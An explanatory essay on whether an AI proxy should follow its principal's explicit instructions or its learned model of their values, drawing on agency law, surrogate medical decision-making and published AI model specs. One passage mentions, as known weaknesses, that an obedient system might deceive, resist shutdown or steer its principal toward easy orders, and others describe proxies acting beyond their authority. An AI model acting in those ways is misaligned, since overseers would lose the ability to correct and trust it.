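# Should an AI Proxy Follow Its Principal's Instructions or Its Model of Their Values?

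## What an AI proxy is and what can guide it

An AI proxy is an AI system that decides or acts on behalf of a particular person, called the principal. It may answer the principal's email, book travel, negotiate a price or speak for the principal in a meeting. It faces a difficulty that human agents, attorneys and guardians have long faced. What the principal says, what the proxy believes the principal wants and what the principal wanted last year can call for different actions.

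The difficulty is greater with AI systems because some of them have records of a person's messages and purchases going back years. A system can estimate the person's wishes from these records alone, and that estimate may contradict the person's instructions.

### Proxies, advisers and assistants

An AI proxy acts for a person, whereas an adviser, such as a chatbot that compares two mortgages, leaves the person to choose and act. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on property and agency in the age of AI agents, contrasts authorised agents with browser extensions, which may change how a page looks but leave the user to decide on and execute each transaction. An authorised agent can work inside the user's account, where it compares offers, fills in forms, drafts messages and carries out tasks with several steps. It has no right of its own to be there, and its authority extends only as far as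 the account holder's permission. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) takes the same position from agency law, the body of law about people who act for others, under which an authorised representative needs no separate entitlement but violates the relationship by exceeding the authorisation. A proxy that departs from an instruction therefore has no independent authority to do so, and a defence of the departure normally has to rest on what the principal permitted, meant or would have wanted.

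General assistants also act for people, but they don't need a model of the individual. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an agent with a natural-language interface that plans and executes sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. Such an assistant could buy the same ticket for anyone who typed the same request. In *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026), a system goes beyond a general assistant when its actions depend on a model of how the user thinks or communicates.

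A digital twin is a model built from one person's data to answer or choose as that person would. Many twins are not proxies. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a clinic that uses a twin to simulate how a patient called Diego would react to a change of treatment, though Diego has delegated nothing to it. *From Role to Person* (2026) proposes "twin agents" that stand in for an absent colleague in conversation but must never impersonate the colleague or commit them to anything. Bonagiri and colleagues also imagine a twin that does act as a proxy. It drafts replies, negotiates the calendar and attends minor meetings for a designer called Maya, but it also accepts deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated bluntly.

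Maya's twin differs from Diego's in authority and autonomy. Authority is what the system may do on the person's behalf, from suggesting a reply to spending money. Autonomy is how much it starts without being asked. A system with much autonomy but little authority can only make unrequested suggestions, while one with much of both can commit its principal to something before the principal knows about it.

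### How developers build a proxy

The simplest method is to write instructions. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out digital work, lists what a delegated task has to specify: an objective, constraints, resources, permissions and the conditions for completion. Instructions for booking a flight might specify a return ticket to Lisbon in the second week of May, a price under $400, the card to use, and that the task is finished when the confirmation arrives. The underlying language model has to fill in whatever the instructions leave open, using general training that reflects many people rather than this principal in particular.

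Developers can give a proxy a stored profile or memory. The system keeps notes on the principal (such as their home airport, their preference for aisle seats and their curt replies to salesmen) and a record of past dealings, then retrieves what is relevant to the task. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) lists profile modelling and memory among the four capabilities such agents need, along with planning and the execution of actions. It describes personalisation as affecting the agent's whole chain of decisions as well as the wording of its replies.

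A third method is to train the system on the person's own words and choices. According to The Star's *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026), Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, built a double of himself with Anthropic's model Claude and fed it his podcast interviews and public writing, along with internal communications. He first used it to help him write drafts, then opened it to more than 1,000 employees, who can talk a matter over with the "Jeremy Allaire skill" before they bring it to him.

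"Training" may be an imprecise word here. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* uses "skill" for a folder of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent loads when a task requires it. If Allaire's double is a skill in that sense, Claude reads the material about him without any change to its internal parameters. Fine-tuning would adjust those parameters using the person's data. A principal who wants to know what the proxy has learned can read a skill's folder and correct a line in it, which isn't possible when the learning is spread across millions of parameters.

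Allaire's double is a borderline case under the definition. The Star says that it holds conversations but mentions no decisions that it makes for him. Still, if an employee drops a proposal after the double objects to it, the objection has had nearly the effect of a decision, however well or badly the double imitates Allaire. TwinCafe, a product for job seekers, raises the same doubt. Stoller (2026), in *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin*, reports that candidates upload a résumé, a LinkedIn profile and work samples to make a twin that recruiters can question about, say, a gap in their employment. TwinCafe's founder, Ashutosh Garg, expects recruiters to send their own agents to ask the questions, so a first interview could involve no humans. The candidate would be answerable for statements that they never made and perhaps never saw. *Habermolt* (2026), which has AI representatives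 deliberate on behalf of absent people, tries to limit that risk by having people write their own input and letting them later inspect and correct what the representative said.

### The instruction, the value model and the earlier wish

Consider a traveller whose proxy books flights. Three times the traveller has ordered the cheap, non-refundable ticket. Now the traveller orders the refundable one.

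An instruction is something the principal has explicitly told the proxy to do or not do, either for one case or as a standing rule. Here, following the instruction means choosing the refundable ticket.

The proxy's value model is its learned estimate of what the principal wants and cares about. It may be a line in a profile ("watches prices closely") or a pattern spread across a network's parameters. It can draw on stated preferences (what people say they want) and revealed preferences (what their choices suggest they want). If it is based on little more than three purchases of cheap tickets, the proxy will recommend another cheap ticket.

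Suppose the cheap, non-refundable ticket costs $200 and the refundable one $320, and write *p* for the chance that the traveller will have to cancel. The refundable ticket costs $320 if the trip goes ahead and nothing if it does not, so its average cost is 320 × (1 − *p*), which is below $200 when *p* exceeds 0.375. A traveller who cares only about average cost will therefore buy the cheap ticket for three fairly certain trips and the refundable one for a doubtful fourth, without any change in their values. A proxy that only counts purchases will treat these choices as contradictory, but one that also estimates the traveller's beliefs about the trip may not. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a general reason to want the second kind of proxy: people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of those things and a poor target in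 itself.

The principal's earlier wishes can also guide the proxy. A value model uses the past as evidence of what the person wants today, whereas an appeal to earlier wishes gives them weight of their own, just as a promise still counts when the person who made it would rather not keep it. In the traveller's case, the earlier wishes carry little weight because each of the three orders covered one trip and expired with it. If the traveller had once written "always book the cheapest fare" in the proxy's settings, that would be a standing instruction, and the proxy would have to work out whether the new order repeals it or makes a single exception. The wording of the order does not settle this, and the answer determines what the proxy should buy next time.

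### Several meanings of "what the person wants"

Doing what a principal wants can mean different things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes several goals that a designer might set for an agent and finds problems with each. The discussion mostly concerns one person and one agent.

An agent that follows *instructions* does what the person tells it to do, but it can take them too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. If the only refundable seat left were in business class and cost $2,000, a literal proxy would buy it to follow the traveller's order.

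An agent that follows *expressed intentions* does what the person meant. The traveller presumably meant to get the money back if the trip fell through, so this proxy would reject a fare that counts as refundable but is refunded in vouchers. Gabriel notes that an agent may need a good grasp of the person's preferences and values to interpret their intentions well. This makes obeying harder to separate from inferring, because even a proxy designed only to obey will use something like a value model to understand the instruction. An intention may also be misinformed or harmful, even when the agent interprets it perfectly.

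*Revealed preferences* are inferred from choices, which the agent can observe and respond to without waiting for orders. But many different sets of preferences would make the same behaviour optimal, a problem that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy. Three purchases of a cheap, non-refundable ticket could come from a traveller who loves bargains, one who was sure of the dates or one who never noticed the refundable option. Past choices are also a poor guide to rare situations, such as emergencies. Gabriel's deeper objection is that behaviour lacks authority, because people choose things that harm them, and people who have had little learn to want little. A traveller who bought the non-refundable fare because she could never spare the extra $120 has hardly revealed a preference for it.

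The agent could instead follow *informed preferences*, meaning what the person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. If the traveller's credit card already insures against cancellation, an informed traveller might well take the cheap ticket. But nobody can observe an informed preference, so the designer has to filter the preferences people do show, and someone has to choose the filter. A fully informed person could also still have self-destructive aims.

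The agent could also serve the person's *interests*, or what is objectively best for them, including their health, security, social relationships and autonomy. If the traveller is deep in debt, this may favour the cheap fare whatever the traveller says. Gabriel sees much merit in this approach, partly because people agree more about the core of well-being than about which aims are rational. But he doesn't think it is enough, because an act such as theft can be in someone's interest and still be wrong. His sixth candidate is moral values, which can combine some direction by the principal with limits that protect everyone else. Values in this sense concern what an agent morally ought to do, whereas a value model estimates what one person cares about.

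### Deciding for someone who cannot decide

These distinctions already arise in medicine and law, where someone else has to choose for a patient who lacks capacity. Capacity is the legally recognised ability to make a given decision for oneself. Tests of capacity commonly assess whether the person can understand the relevant information and appreciate the likely consequences of each option. A person may have capacity for one kind of decision and lack it for another.

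Substituted judgment means that a surrogate uses what they know of the patient to decide as the patient would have decided if they had capacity. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, most statutes have surrogates follow any written advance directive (an instruction the patient gave while competent), then substituted judgment, and then the patient's best interests.

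The best-interests standard means choosing what is best for the person, all things considered. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* points out that the standard must rest on more than the person's own preferences, or it would become substituted judgment. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 nonetheless requires decision-makers to consider the person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, and *Can ‘Best Interests’ derail the trolley?* calls the choice between the two standards a false dichotomy. English judges still distinguish between them. *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and best Interests* criticises a ruling in which Mr Justice Baker held that the court should consider what the patient would likely have decided, but must base its decision on the patient's best interests.

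Substituted judgment resembles what a digital twin does, and best interests resembles the last of Gabriel's goals for one person's agent. The comparison is imperfect because substituted judgment keeps the person's quirks, including choices that a well-informed observer would call mistakes, whereas informed preferences filter those mistakes out. More importantly, surrogates reconstruct a patient's choice because the patient cannot make it, while the traveller can choose and has just done so. A proxy may need its value model to understand the traveller's order, but estimating the traveller's wishes well does not make it a surrogate for someone who has lost the capacity to decide.

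### When the guides disagree

For many bookings, the choice of guide doesn't matter because the instruction and the value model lead to the same fare. Suppose the calendar shows a hospital appointment that could be postponed to the week of the trip. A value model that takes account of the traveller's beliefs will predict that the traveller wants the refundable fare. The traveller's instruction is also to buy that fare, so the proxy can buy it without anyone settling which guide it followed.

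Without the calendar entry, the instruction and the value model may conflict. The order could be accidental. The traveller could know something about the trip that the proxy does not, or the value model could have mistaken three months of tight money for a lasting preference. The proxy can't tell which from the disagreement alone. At the fares above, a refundable ticket that the traveller did not really want wastes $120, and a cheap ticket bought against a sound order wastes $200 if the trip falls through. Messaging the traveller takes a few seconds, but it only helps if the traveller is awake and the fare holds until the reply comes.

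## The case for following instructions

The proxy may be right that the traveller would take the cheap fare if they knew their credit card already insured the trip. The case for buying the refundable ticket anyway is that the traveller is entitled to make the choice, even if the proxy is a good judge of what they would want.

### Authority over one's own affairs

The argument starts from the premise that competent adults have authority over their own affairs. Lillehammer, in *Autonomy, consent and the "non-ideal" case*, reports that much of the recent literature treats autonomy as the capacity and freedom to be the main judge and executor of how one's life goes. On this view, a person's capacity to govern themselves limits what others, including the state, may do to them, which is why others often need that person's consent.

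This premise is stronger than the claim that people usually know best what is good for them. Authority that rested only on superior knowledge would shrink whenever someone else came to know more, and a proxy with ten years of receipts may know more about the traveller's spending than the traveller does. The philosopher David Enoch offered different grounds in a 2020 article, arguing that consent matters because autonomy is valuable, and that an autonomous life is, other things being equal, better for being autonomous. A person can therefore lose something even when another party decides well for them.

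The next premise is that a principal exercises this authority by giving an instruction. The order to buy the refundable ticket is evidence of the traveller's wishes, but it also changes what the proxy must do, much as signing a lease commits a tenant as well as showing that they like the flat. If the traveller had only remarked that refundable tickets are sensible, the proxy would have learned about the traveller's tastes without receiving an order.

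A prediction of the principal's choice gives the proxy information but not permission. If a pollster correctly predicted every ballot in a town, the town would still have to hold the vote. Likewise, a proxy that buys the cheap ticket because its value model correctly predicts that the traveller would agree still acts without permission.

The argument covers only the traveller's own affairs, so it gives the traveller no authority over a colleague's money. It also counts more heavily against replacing an order than against questioning or declining it. The traveller still makes the choice if the proxy mentions the card's insurance and asks whether they still want the refundable fare, but not if it buys the other ticket.

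### "She would have said yes"

Suppose the airline has oversold the flight and offers $300 to anyone who will leave three hours later. The proxy correctly predicts that the traveller would accept, and it accepts for her without asking, though she is at home with her phone in her hand. She may well be pleased, but she has lost the chance to refuse, to hold out for $400 or to raise a reason that isn't in her records.

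Fox (2014), in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, credits the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin with refuting the idea that hypothetical consent can bind a person as actual consent does. In one of Dworkin's examples, the owner of a painting doesn't know its value and would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday the owner learns what it is worth. Nobody can demand it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that the owner would have agreed on Monday.

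That example depends partly on the owner's ignorance. Medicine is a harder test because the evidence about a patient's wishes can be very good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention on a capable adult without her consent is impermissible even if it would help her and she had repeatedly agreed to it before changing her mind. The entry makes exceptions for trivial interventions and for severe danger to third parties. Accepting a lunch invitation for someone on a guess is closer to a trivial intervention than accepting a job for them.

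People can also consent in advance to being predicted. The traveller could have told the proxy to take any offer above $250 for a delay of less than four hours, or to use its judgement about such offers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) applies this idea to personal data. Its system predicts which data a user would let an agent see, and the paper suggests acting only on confident predictions and referring uncertain ones to the user. It also found that each person's preferences were highly consistent within specific contexts, which makes such predictions feasible. But a confidence threshold only reduces mistakes. If a system is right 95% of the time, it gets 10 out of 200 permissions wrong, and the authority argument also applies to the 190 it gets right. The user's decision to switch the system on justifies those 190, provided the user understood what it would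 do.

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch gives hypothetical consent more weight than Dworkin did. He distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the final say, from non-alienation, which is living in keeping with one's own deep commitments. Predicting a principal's wishes can help with non-alienation. For example, a proxy that knows its principal is a vegetarian can avoid booking a steakhouse for her birthday. But the prediction cannot give her the final say, because she has said nothing. A good value model is therefore worth having when nobody can reach the principal, but it is a poor substitute for her answer when she can give one.

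### Emergencies

Doctors routinely treat unconscious patients who have not consented. Broadview Press' *Bioethics Legal and Clinical Case Studies* accepts that doctors may waive informed consent in a genuine emergency, and Liang warns in *Informed consent* that a delay in obtaining it may have devastating consequences for the patient. By the same reasoning, an AI proxy might seem justified in presuming its principal's consent to something far less serious than surgery, such as buying a plane ticket.

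The surgeon's case differs from most bookings because the patient can't answer, she may die if the surgeon waits until she can, and the surgeon knows of no refusal. Liang tells emergency physicians to learn when patients can refuse treatment as well as when consent is unnecessary. An emergency therefore lets doctors presume consent when a patient hasn't stated a choice, but it doesn't give them a general power to overrule people.

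The surgeon also doesn't usually need a detailed model of the patient. A hospital will operate on a stranger because nearly everyone in that condition would want to live. The surgery example therefore gives little support to a proxy that relies on subtle predictions about one person's tastes.

Some situations come close to the surgeon's. Suppose the traveller is in the air and offline when the airline cancels her next flight. One seat remains on the following flight, and the proxy can hold it for free for 24 hours so she can decide when she lands. If she had told the proxy to spend nothing more without asking, it could still hold the seat, but it couldn't buy a $600 ticket because it thought she would have approved.

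### Checking what the proxy did

There is also a practical argument for instructions, which is that compliance is easier to check. If a traveller told the proxy to buy a refundable ticket under $400, she, her employer or a court can compare that instruction with the receipt. To check whether the proxy did what she would have wanted, they first have to establish what that was, and they can't rely on the proxy's own estimate because that is what they are disputing.

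AI companies give similar reasons for writing rules for their models. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that clear rules make violations easier to identify and don't require trust in the good sense of whoever follows them. OpenAI has published its rules as the Model Spec, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. Writing such tests requires first deciding what counts as following the rules.

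Users also want to be able to check what an agent does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that participants cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. It recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked it to do. For example, a proxy may have permission to spend $2,000 on the traveller's card without her having asked it to.

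Instructions provide this advantage only if they settle what the agent should do. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote standing rules for an agent and set most of them to "ask". When the agent asked, they approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. Their rules had postponed the decisions until they were less inclined to refuse. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that seeking consent for every decision would fail as cookie banners did, because people get used to clicking. It also warns that when one agent passes work to another, the second may carry on after the user has withdrawn consent, so even a clear order from the traveller may be out of date.

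The contrast is less sharp when the value model consists of written notes. But an auditor can tell whether the cheap ticket was the right purchase from the instruction "refundable", and not from the note "watches prices closely".

### Literal wording and intended meaning

No instruction covers everything a proxy needs to know. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may borrow money or undercut a shop owned by the user's brother. Agency law requires agents to follow lawful instructions, but the paper notes that instructions are often, if not always, open to interpretation, so agents must use discretion. It also cites the legal scholar DeMott's observation that an agent might depart from instructions simply by reading them from a different perspective.

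A defender of obedience therefore has to allow inference, but can limit it to finding out what the traveller asked for. The proxy is still interpreting her order when it rejects a fare refunded in vouchers. If it decides that someone so careful with money would be better off with the cheap ticket, it is replacing her order with one it thinks she should have given, even if both decisions rest on the same three purchases.

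The alignment proposal "do what I mean and check" builds on this distinction. It concerns artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad, humanlike abilities, but it fits a personal proxy well. The system's central goal is to carry out what its principal means by what they say. It learns how people use words and what they usually mean, but it doesn't form a theory of what its principal wants from life and act on that theory.

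The system checks with its principal much as a good employee would. When asked for a report, it says which report it will prepare, where it will get the figures and when it will finish, so the principal can correct it before work begins. Even if it is sure that the principal badly needs a holiday, it doesn't arrange a month's cover without asking. It must also leave room for later instructions, so it doesn't commit an entire budget to a plan the principal hasn't seen. In the traveller's case it might reply, "Refundable to your card, $320, leaving Tuesday. Shall I buy it?"

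Following instructions is attractive because nobody has to specify the principal's values completely in advance. The principal can correct misunderstandings as they arise. But the proposal itself describes substantial weaknesses. Checking achieves little if the system is already deceptive. A system too focused on following instructions might resist shutdown so that it could follow future orders, or steer its principal towards orders that are easy to fulfil. Obedience also leaves power with whoever gives the orders, however foolish or vicious they are.

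### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies have written rules about how far to read beyond a request. In its constitution (Askell and colleagues, 21 January 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and that wording was still on its website in late November. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content rewritten, so substantial changes would be too liberal.

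Askell and Carlsmith also limit how far Claude should guess at what a user "really" wants. They say it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If it disagrees with the way a user wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should still attempt the fix the user's way. If it notices other bugs, it should point them out without necessarily fixing them. A proxy built on these principles would tell the traveller about the card's insurance and then buy what she ordered.

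OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) tells the model, under the heading "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions", to consider context and underlying intent, and to seek confirmation before a costly action if the user seems to have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not". The spec also limits how far the model may act on its inferences. The model may advise a user who is in a dispute with a colleague, but must never message the colleague on its own initiative to resolve it. Once the user and the model have agreed on the scope of a task, the model has to stay within it, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. In the spec's example of a business trip to London, the model confirms the dates, a $4,000 budget and the account it will use before it books anything.

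OpenAI revised the document on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no changes to these rules for either date, though both entries mention small edits.

Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules, while OpenAI puts more weight on an explicit order of authority. But they agree that a model should use inference to understand a request, not to take over the user's decision. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave the way their documents describe. Both also limit the user's authority. Their own rules come first, and the developer of a travel app, for example, can restrict what its users may ask for.

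### The case for a representative with judgement

The opposing view is that orders matter because of the purposes they serve. The traveller doesn't value refundability for its own sake, and a representative who understands why she wants it can sometimes serve her better than one who follows the order.

The idea of "model integrity" develops this view. An AI system has model integrity if it acts consistently on coherent values that people can inspect, so that they can predict its conduct where no rule applies. A person might want an assistant who complies but a co-founder with principles. One argument is that rules are brittle. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, prompted about 200 revisions to the company's content moderation guidelines in four years. Another is that rules guide a search poorly. An agent given only a maximum price and a list of requirements for a festival site will reject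 any field that fails them. An agent that understands why the organisers want the festival might get a site those rules would have excluded by offering the landowner a share of the proceeds to restore the land.

The evidence for this approach is thin so far. Its proponents fine-tuned a small, 8-billion-parameter language model on conversations that involved explicit values, and asked 78 crowd workers to evaluate its answers. The model lectured people less, and participants found its responses more interesting, but the proponents called the results inconclusive. People who enjoy a model's advice may also still be unhappy with what it does in their absence.

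A defender of instructions can accept much of this. An order's purpose already helps determine what it means, and the festival organisers can give their agent wide discretion by instructing it to negotiate freely within a budget. The co-founder comparison is weaker than it looks, because a co-founder has a stake in the company and a right to a say in running it, while a proxy has neither. Model integrity also concerns the system's own values, and a proxy could act on those with perfect consistency while misrepresenting its principal.

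OpenAI says greater intelligence can't by itself determine which trade-offs to make when values conflict. But the company also concedes that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour. Askell and Carlsmith would reserve firm rules mainly for cases where errors have severe consequences, individual judgement may be unreliable or flexibility would encourage manipulation. A proxy that spends someone's money based on emails from strangers may meet all three conditions.

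The disagreement is hardest to settle when circumstances change after an order is given and the principal cannot be reached. Suppose the traveller wants the ticket for a conference in Lisbon, and an hour after she gives the order, the organisers move the conference to Porto. Buying the Lisbon ticket would follow her instruction but would not get her to the conference, so her evident purpose is reason enough to wait. She might want a ticket to Porto instead, but she has not asked for one. If the last seat sells before she replies, she loses it because the proxy waited. The formal case for disobedience starts from losses of this kind.

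## What the law asks of people who act for others

Under American agency law, an agent's authority ends when circumstances change in a way that should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. If a traveller ordered a ticket to Lisbon for a conference that then moved to Porto, a human travel agent who heard about the move would lose the authority to buy the ticket, even if the traveller never cancelled the order.

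This is section 3.09 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, whose main provisions appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics that summarises American case law. Its Restatements aren't statutes, but Cheong, Hua and colleagues report in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that courts and legislatures widely treat this one as authoritative.

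### Authority and obedience

An agency relationship begins when two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent becomes a fiduciary, someone the law requires to act loyally and carefully for another person.

How much an agent may do depends partly on inference. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, along with anything "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. A driver who has to take a package across the country can therefore buy fuel on the principal's behalf without a separate order. The agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act. If the agent knows the principal gives a word a particular meaning, that meaning applies. Otherwise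 the agent must read the word as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the duty of loyalty.

Open Casebook also gives the example of Paul, who hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. Adam can sign an ordinary purchase agreement, but not one that sends Paul's claims over childhood bullying to arbitration, even if the seller turns out to be the bully. In a real case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), an attorney who handled a client's tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form, and the court held that the attorney had no authority to do so. By the same test, a human agent who clicks "I agree" on an airline's website could accept the baggage rules, which are incidental to buying a ticket, but could not waive unrelated legal claims.

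Section 8.09 requires the agent to follow all lawful instructions and to stay within the authority the principal has given. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for no more than $100. An agent who has heard of recent problems with the Postal Service, which charges $75, may reasonably pay UPS $95 instead. But an agent who spends $150 may have to cover the extra $50.

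A human agent therefore needs something like a value model, just as an obedient proxy does. But section 2.02 also requires the agent's view of the principal's objectives to fit what she has communicated, so the agent can't replace her order with an inference about what she wants.

### The traveller's ticket under agency law

Suppose a human agent has the same records as the proxy. The traveller's three earlier purchases are part of the context, but they can't make "refundable" mean "non-refundable", so the agent must buy the $320 ticket. If the agent buys the $200 ticket instead and the trip is cancelled, the agent would probably owe her the $200 she can't get back. If the trip goes ahead, she is $120 better off and has little to sue for, but the agent has still broken the duty to obey.

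Those purchases matter more if the only refundable seat costs $2,000. An agent who knows how carefully she spends could hardly believe that her order covered that fare, so should ask before buying it. If an order has two plausible meanings and the traveller is answering messages, the agent should also ask, because a guess is hard to defend as reasonable when a short message would have settled the matter. If the airline pays the agent a commission, section 8.06 requires the agent to disclose the material facts and get her consent. Agents must also pass on facts they know the principal would want. The agent would have to mention that her credit card insures the trip, and then buy the refundable ticket if she still wanted it.

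The agent may depart from an order in far fewer cases. An agent has no duty to follow an unlawful instruction, but Cheong and colleagues note that one who refuses must tell the principal. Changed circumstances can also stop an agent from carrying out an order, as with the Lisbon ticket, but the agent isn't then automatically authorised to do something else. If the traveller had said "get me to the conference", buying a ticket to Porto at a similar price might be incidental to her objective. If she had asked only for a ticket to Lisbon, the agent would be guessing what she wanted.

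Section 47 of the older Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958) set out a rule for emergencies. If something unforeseen happened and the agent could not practicably reach the principal, the agent could do what they reasonably believed necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the interests in their care. This rule would support holding a seat for a traveller who is in the air much more readily than buying her a different holiday.

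An agent who simply disagrees with a lawful order can argue against it, but must then comply or resign. Resignation takes effect only when the principal has notice of it, so the agent can't quietly give up and let the fare expire. An agent also has to step aside if they have a conflict of interest that they can't remove and the principal won't accept.

Earlier wishes have little independent weight here, because section 2.01 measures authority at the time the agent acts. A standing instruction to "always book the cheapest fare" applies until the agent learns of a different order from the traveller. The agent may still need to ask whether the new order changes the rule for later trips. But while the traveller has capacity, the agent can't hold her to the old rule on the grounds that it reflects her values better.

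### When the principal can no longer give orders

Under section 3.08, an agent's authority ends once the agent has notice that the principal has permanently lost capacity or that a court has found the principal to lack capacity. This is when the principal may need an agent most. A power of attorney, a document in which a person appoints someone to act for them, often in matters of money and property, can keep the agent's authority in force. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many US states have adopted, these powers survive incapacity unless the document says otherwise, according to commentary published by the Iowa Legislature.

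Section 114 of the model law sets the agent's duties. In the West Virginia Legislature's version, *Agent's duties*, the agent's first duty is to meet the principal's reasonable expectations, but only those the agent "actually" knows. If the agent knows of none, the agent must act in the principal's best interest. The agent must also act in good faith and within the scope of the document. These duties apply whatever else the document says.

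Suppose the traveller appoints her sister under a power of attorney and then has a stroke that leaves her unable to manage her affairs. The sister has to book her a flight to a specialist clinic. If the traveller once told her that she expects refundable tickets for medical trips, the sister should follow that expectation. If the sister knows only about the three cheap tickets the traveller bought for trips that were fairly certain, she has little evidence of what the traveller would expect for a trip that depends on her health. The sister then has to consider the traveller's best interest. If there is a 50% chance of cancellation, the refundable ticket costs $160 on average and the cheap one $200, so the refundable ticket is the better choice.

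This wording is hard to apply to a value model. If a proxy estimates an 80% chance that the traveller would expect the cheap fare, it is unclear whether anyone "actually knows" her expectation, because section 114 sets no percentage at which an estimate becomes knowledge. It would be safer to treat the estimate as evidence of what is good for her and give it less priority than an expectation she had made known. The expectation also has to be reasonable, so an agent could not rely on section 114 to spend her last savings on a first-class seat just because she once said she expected one.

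States have changed the model in ways that affect the ranking. The Maine Legislature's *Agent's duties* also puts the principal's known expectations first, but replaces best interest with the standards that apply to trustees. According to the text on FindLaw, Utah adds a duty to comply with the terms of the power of attorney, which gives the principal's written instructions explicit force.

### Wishes in English law and at the United Nations

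England applies the best-interests standard more broadly. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone who decides for an adult lacking capacity must act in that person's best interests, even an attorney the person chose. Section 4 requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, as far as these can reasonably be found out, and particularly any written statements the person made while they had capacity. The decision-maker must also consider the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the person's decision, and any other factors the person would have considered.

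The section contains no formula for weighing these things. In *Aintree v James* (2013), a Supreme Court case about life-sustaining treatment, Lady Hale said the purpose of the test was to look at matters from the patient's point of view, but that the patient's wishes need not prevail.

The traveller's present feelings count more clearly under Section 4 than under the American power of attorney statute. If she is frightened of flying after her stroke, the person booking her trip must take that into account, even though she lacks the capacity to choose the transport herself. That person must also encourage her to take part in the decision so far as reasonably practicable, and consider whether she may regain capacity. If the trip can wait until she does, that may be a reason not to book it yet. Where practicable and appropriate, the person booking should also consult her carers and anyone she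 has named. A proxy that relied only on her past purchases would omit much of this inquiry.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee called on states to replace systems in which others decide for disabled adults with systems that support them in making their own decisions. It said that if significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, decisions should be based on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgement of the person's best interests. The committee monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which Britain has ratified and the United States has signed but not ratified. The committee's comments carry weight as interpretations of the treaty but don't override national statutes.

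The UN standard applies only after serious attempts to communicate with the person. Both the standard and a digital twin involve interpreting evidence about one particular person, but predicting the traveller's answer from old email would not excuse anyone from spending an afternoon with her, or from noticing that she smiles at photographs of the sea. The standard also differs from substituted judgment, which depends on what she would have chosen if she had capacity. The UN standard concerns the will and preferences she has as she is, though it gives less guidance when her lasting commitments and present wishes conflict.

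### What American law says about AI agents

None of these rules makes an AI proxy a legal agent. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered Perplexity's AI assistant, which shopped on Amazon for users. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised computer access. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site. According to JOLT Digest, the court distinguished the user's consent from the platform's permission and held that Perplexity lost its right to access the site when Amazon withdrew permission.

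The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) says the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to address how this law applies to such tools.

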